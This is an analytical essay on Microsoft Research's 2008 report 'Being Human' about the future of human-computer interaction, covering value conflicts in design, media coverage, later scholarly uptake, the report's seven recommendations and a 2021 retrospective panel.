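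Friedman and colleagues have a partial answer. They let a team start with a technology or a setting instead of a value, and they warn that unexpected values often emerge once people use a system, so designers should make systems easy to change. Fieldwork is also hard without some idea of what to look for. The Clock partly supports both sides. Its designers had the wrong value at the top of their list, as Le Dantec and colleagues might have predicted, but visiting families beforehand had not corrected it.

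### Who decides when values conflict?

Once teams have identified the right values, they still have to choose between them. Harper and colleagues want teams to examine trade-offs "in a systematic way", but they don't provide a method for doing so. Friedman and colleagues suggest treating a conflict as a constraint on the design, because a cleverer design may serve both values. For example, the Clock's vague locations reassured families without revealing exactly where anyone was. Where no such design exists, Friedman and colleagues recommend a good deal of discussion among the people affected. They ask whether moral values such as privacy should outweigh preferences such as taste, but they don't say how to rank one moral value against another.

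The most developed example in Being Human is UrbanSim, a program that predicts how a city will grow under different transport and land-use policies. Some residents want walkable neighbourhoods, while others want room for businesses or a quick drive to work. The developers committed themselves to fairness, accountability and democracy, and tried to stay neutral on other values. Residents and planners can choose the results that matter to them and debate the policies. Staying neutral took work, because the program needed a finer map to model walking than to model cars alone.

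This is a sensible way to avoid imposing the designers' values, but it depends on a city having a government that can make the final decision. A company designing a phone usually has no equivalent, so somebody in the company has to choose.

*Being Human* suggests that no list or formula could make such choices, because values are too entangled, and that HCI researchers need help from other disciplines. Economists can work out what a team gives up by choosing one option over another, and philosophers can investigate the ethics. The report is right to reject a fixed ranking, since the answer can depend on the setting, as it did with tracking children and staff.

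But other disciplines can't answer every design question. For the television clips, an economist could estimate what broadcasters would lose, and a philosopher could explain when sharing becomes exploitation. The team would still have to decide whether users could send each other any file they liked, and the experts might disagree. The editors give plenty of advice about whom to consult, but they don't say who should make the decision or whether the people it affects should have a vote.

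## How was the report received, and what came of its recommendations?

When the report came out, Harper told Knies that the editors wanted attention from the public, the media, governments and universities, and hoped to prompt longer books, conferences and more reports. Media coverage followed within days, though most of it focused on the gadgets.

### Headlines about 2020

The BBC's story opened with a prediction that the terms "interface" and "user" would be obsolete by 2020, according to *Microsoft Research and the future of human computer interaction*, a blog post by the design consultancy Experientia that quotes the story at length. The report's editors made a weaker claim. They thought that old notions of the interface were becoming almost obsolete, and they wanted researchers to remember that people are also consumers, creators and players. Their first recommendation still calls for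 "new ways of understanding users".

The BBC story reported the editors' worries, including their comparison between clever computers and the calculator and their warning that people might lose control of themselves and the world around them. But the passages that Experientia quotes do not mention human values.

Other outlets conveyed even less of the report's argument when they retold the story. Gulf News' *Machines of future will be able to read human mind* has nothing about mind reading in its text, only the BBC's line that computers will anticipate what people want. It also quotes Bill Buxton, the Microsoft researcher who inspired the report's title, complaining that "the human is not considered part of the process". This is close to the editors' main point, but few readers would have guessed it from the headline. KurzweilAI's *Human-Computer Interaction in the Year 2020* (2008) lists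 seven conclusions, from thousands of computers per user to robots that learn, none of them about values.

A columnist for the British trade magazine *Computing* admitted to hoping for robot butlers and a hovercar. The columnist wrote that, according to Microsoft, machines would soon recognise our problems and build solutions for us. The report's editors had argued nearly the opposite, that people should work out what they value before anyone builds anything.

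Readers mostly argued about whether the technology would arrive. When OSNews' *Computing in 2020* shared a story about erasing the boundary between human and PC, one reader brought up the flying cars that never came and insisted that nothing would replace the keyboard. A blogger, in *Human-computer interfacing (HCI) by 2020* (2008), found the same story "kinda creepy", mostly because so much of it sounded plausible.

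Science|Business gave the recommendations far more space and quoted both Sellen and Rodden, but it opened with a device for sending kisses and left out the recommendation that HCI should define its limits. Some of Sellen's remarks also appear word for word in Softpedia's *A Microsoft perspective*, so they probably came from Microsoft's publicity material. If so, that material gave journalists the argument about values. Softpedia printed the argument next to an assurance that the graphical interface then in use would "without a doubt" be obsolete in 2020.

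The editors are partly to blame if readers missed the recommendations. They put a date in the title, opened with twenty pages on changes in computers, daily life and society, and left the recommendations until page 80, so even a sympathetic reader could stop before reaching them. *Being human and the future* (2008), a blog post by a former student of human factors, praises the report for putting people at the centre of technology and summarises its forecasts in detail, but skips the agenda for HCI and refers readers to the report for more. The post does make one good objection to the forecasts, which is that everyone might go back to sharing a kind of mainframe in the form of the cloud. That was a better guess than the report's forecast of thousands of computers each.

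### What designers made of it

In a post, Experientia calls the BBC's video unimpressive because all the examples were "technology-driven rather than people-driven". It then reprints the forum's questions and long quotations from Harper.

In May 2008 Erik Stolterman, a design researcher who had co-written *Thoughtful Interaction Design*, reviewed all four parts of the report on the blog *Transforming Grounds*. Stolterman found the first part, on the changing world, interesting and thoughtful, and considered the second, on the five transformations, the most important. Stolterman especially liked the questions at the end of each section, which were easy to understand but very hard to answer. Stolterman found the third part, which contains the new design stage and the case studies, "maybe a bit disappointing" because many researchers were already exploring most of it, but called the recommendations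 great and some of them unexpected.

Stolterman's review was friendly, but he was disappointed by the third part, which contains the editors' main proposal. He doesn't name the researchers who had already proposed the same thing, though those working on value sensitive design would be an obvious example. His praise for the recommendations is a little odd, because the first of them largely repeats that proposal.

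A reader, Nicolas Makelberge, replied that the report was "profoundly uninteresting". Makelberge argued that technologists should leave the large human questions to authors, philosophers and artists, because what matters about a tool such as a knife is how people use it. Makelberge objected in particular to the report's epigraph, a 1966 passage by the journalist Norman Cousins, as an example of the belief that technology will solve such questions. But Cousins only asked whether computers would make it easier or harder for people to know who they are. The editors also wanted more philosophers involved, so they disagreed with Makelberge less than the comment suggests, but unlike Makelberge they denied that technologies are neutral. Stolterman thought Makelberge's argument too simple but agreed that people should read more classics.

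Stolterman had already told all the students in the department to read the report, and Knies had written that it seemed certain to become required reading. VU Amsterdam's *creative technology* course page also lists it as a resource and reproduces its statement that technologies are not neutral.

### The report in later research

The longest of the three discussions considered here is in *The Changing Face of Human-Computer Interaction in the Age of Ubiquitous Computing* (Rogers, 2009), which summarises the report and takes its five transformations as a starting point. Rogers was one of the report's editors, so this shows that Rogers still believed in the agenda a year later, but it can't count as independent influence.

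Rogers develops the argument, especially on the monitoring of older people. In one care home, researchers put load sensors in the beds to track residents' weight, but the sensors could also show how well someone was sleeping, or that somebody else had got into the bed. At the Fraunhofer Institute in Germany, researchers were putting sensors in toilets, taps, carpets and toothpaste tubes. Rogers thought such projects were well meant but possibly naive about privacy and self-respect, and wanted HCI researchers to find out whether people minded.

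A team can start with a story, which lets it ask people what they would accept before it has built anything. Rogers retells one by other researchers about Peter, an overweight businessman who tries an imaginary system called DietMon. His glasses photograph any food he looks at for more than three seconds, and the system texts him the calories. A chip in his wrist tracks how his body responds to what he eats and reports to his doctor.

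Liam Bannon's *Reimagining HCI* (2011) covers the report in only a few sentences. Bannon calls the report "instructive", describes its main message as the need to consider values more explicitly in design, and asks what this might mean. The article doesn't discuss the report's added design stage or its recommendations.

Bannon's own examples, monitoring in old people's homes and recording everything a person does, are very close to the editors' concerns. Bannon argues that round-the-clock monitoring may save an older person's life without adding to their dignity, and that researchers often give more weight to what doctors and engineers want to measure than to the person's need for company and a sense of purpose. He also argues against recording everything, because forgetting lets new ideas take root. Bannon had already published an article in defence of forgetting in 2006, before the forum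 met, so the overlap is not a sign of the report's influence.

A better test is whether specialists in values used the report. Shilton's *Values and Ethics in Human-Computer Interaction* (2018) reviews thirty years of research on the subject. It cites work by Friedman and Cockton, the criticism by Le Dantec and colleagues, and a 1993 paper on privacy that Sellen co-wrote, but neither *Being Human* nor the 2009 article. One review can't settle the matter, since reviewers omit work for many reasons, but a report that had redirected research on values would probably have appeared in it.

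Shilton also reports that 20 papers in the ACM's digital library mentioned "human values" in 2000, 113 in 2010 and more than 210 in 2017. The number grew by about 19% a year in the first period and 9% in the second, when scholarly publishing as a whole was growing by 8–9% a year. Interest in the subject therefore rose quickly during a decade that was mostly over when the report appeared, then roughly kept pace with publishing as a whole. These counts can't show the effect of any one publication, and a paper may mention human values without studying them. Still, they fit a report that joined an existing movement better than one that started it.

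### Seven recommendations

Harper and colleagues end the report with seven recommendations for HCI:

1. Revisit the methods for understanding users, building prototypes and evaluating the results.
2. Be explicit about what the field covers and what it doesn't.
3. Learn to work with other disciplines, such as architecture, economics and philosophy.
4. Teach HCI to children.
5. Give future researchers broader and more advanced training.
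6. Engage with government, policy and society.
7. Design for differences in what people value, whatever their means.

Most of the recommendations in *Being Human* are too general for anyone to tell whether HCI has met them. The editors set no targets and, apart from a few mentions of professional bodies, don't say who should do the work.

The last recommendation also rests on a doubtful claim. The editors quote the novelist William Gibson's remark that the future is already here but unevenly distributed, and say they prefer to read it as being about differences in values, not wealth. They expected people in 2020 to use computing in different ways, but not to be divided into those who had it and those who didn't. The ITU later estimated that about 40% of the world's population did not use the internet in 2020. Respect for different values is a good aim, but a designer who follows this reading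 could assume that people don't want technology when they actually can't afford it.

Three of the recommendations, on schools, government and the limits of the field, are specific enough to compare with what happened.

### Schools

The editors thought that learning to use a word processor or a spreadsheet would no longer be enough for children. They thought children should also learn about the "properties and possibilities" of computing, so that as adults they could help decide how society uses it. The column in *Computing* raised a related worry, that fewer young people would study computing once computers became less noticeable. Harper thought that having machines solve the obvious problems might either discourage young people or free them to try new ideas.

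England did change its school curriculum in September 2014, when the government replaced information and communication technology, a subject that many critics thought was mostly about office software, with a new one called computing. But the campaigners mainly wanted children to learn programming and computer science. Google's chairman, Eric Schmidt, had complained in 2011 that British schools taught pupils to use software without showing them how it is made. One of the leading campaigners, Simon Peyton Jones, worked at the same Microsoft laboratory as Harper and Sellen, but on programming languages.

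The new curriculum therefore did more to address the editors' complaint about word processors than to fulfil their hope that children would study how computers affect society. Five-year-olds began to learn what an algorithm is. Older pupils learn to protect their privacy and identity online, which is useful but mostly concerns their own safety. The computer science GCSE, an optional exam taken at sixteen, does cover the wider effects of technology on society. In November 2025 a review for the government recommended replacing it with a broader GCSE in computing, and the government agreed. None of this shows that the report affected schools, and the campaign for programming is enough to explain the 2014 change.

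### Government

HCI researchers had advised governments on unequal access to computers and on trust and security. The editors wanted researchers to take a wider "advisory or steering role" whenever new kinds of interaction had important consequences for society. Harper told Knies that "blunt regulatory systems", which simply block access to private data or force its release, were no longer good tools, but he didn't describe a better one.

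The clearest case of HCI knowledge entering the law is that of "dark patterns", interfaces that trick people into buying, agreeing or subscribing. Harry Brignull, a designer who had earlier published research with Rogers, coined the term in 2010. In 2019 a Princeton-led team found such tricks on more than a thousand shopping websites, and the US Federal Trade Commission cited the study in a 2022 report. Also in 2022, the European Union passed a law forbidding online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate their users.

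This is much like the role the editors had in mind, and the new rule is more precise than the blunt ones Harper disliked. But the rule came from people who studied how companies profit from bad design, which *Being Human* hardly discusses. The report was right that governments would need HCI, though there is no sign that it brought the two together.

### The limits of the field

The second recommendation is the hardest to reconcile with the rest. Harper and colleagues write that HCI "cannot continue to broaden its concerns indefinitely". They say it should clearly deal with more than it has in the past, but clearly not with every aspect of people's relations with digital technology, and they don't say where it should stop.

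The editors' one example is a division of labour with philosophy, in which HCI designs new things and philosophy explores the values that those things bring into play. Yet they had opened the report by calling on HCI to join the moral investigation of technology, and had just made conceptual analysis, a philosopher's technique, the first stage of "a new HCI". Four recommendations later, they want HCI to advise on the effects of computing "in all aspects of society".

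On the most charitable reading, *Being Human* was meant to limit the work HCI researchers do themselves, not the questions they care about. The third recommendation supports this reading, because it calls for researchers who can recognise when a project needs an economist's analysis and who then leave that analysis to an economist. This is sensible advice that would keep HCI from becoming a poor imitation of many other subjects, but it doesn't help journal editors or conference organisers decide whether a paper is in scope.

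The editors became less definite afterwards. In *Reflecting Human Values in the Digital Age*, they say only that it is "not clear" whether all these concerns fall within the field's scope, and that HCI should join a wider exchange. Writing alone the same year, Rogers warned that the field could "spiral out of control" and lose its identity, and that it would have to decide "what to throw out". Rogers mainly suggested rethinking usability, arguing that using technology had become second nature to most people. If HCI gave up usability, it would lose the expertise that most clearly sets it apart from sociology or philosophy.

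HCI has widened its concerns, as the report's editors wished, but nobody has drawn the boundary they asked for. In 2011 Bannon described the field's core as "everywhere and yet nowhere", and thought it might make more sense to treat some of its branches as separate research programmes. The field has kept growing, and its main annual conference, CHI, accepted about 170 papers in 2008 (estimated from the share that Knies gives for Microsoft) and about 1,250 in 2025. CHI now has a separate reviewing committee for critical computing, sustainability and social justice.

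### Looking back in 2021

In May 2021, Sellen, Rogers and Harper returned to the report in a panel, *HCI 2020*, at that year's online CHI conference. The panel's record also lists Jofish Kaye and Matt Jones as authors, but not Rodden, the report's fourth editor.

In their abstract, the panellists set themselves four questions:

- How good were the forum and the report at spotting trends, and how much did they influence HCI?
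- Which important developments did they miss?
- What were they worth to the field, to the people who took part and to the sponsors?
- What does this history suggest about how to create a similar vision for 2035, and whether it would be worth doing?

The abstract lists these questions but doesn't answer them. They are good questions, and the second presupposes that the forum missed something important. But all five panellists had attended the 2007 forum, so they were much better placed to say how valuable it had been to participants than to judge whether it had changed anyone else's work.
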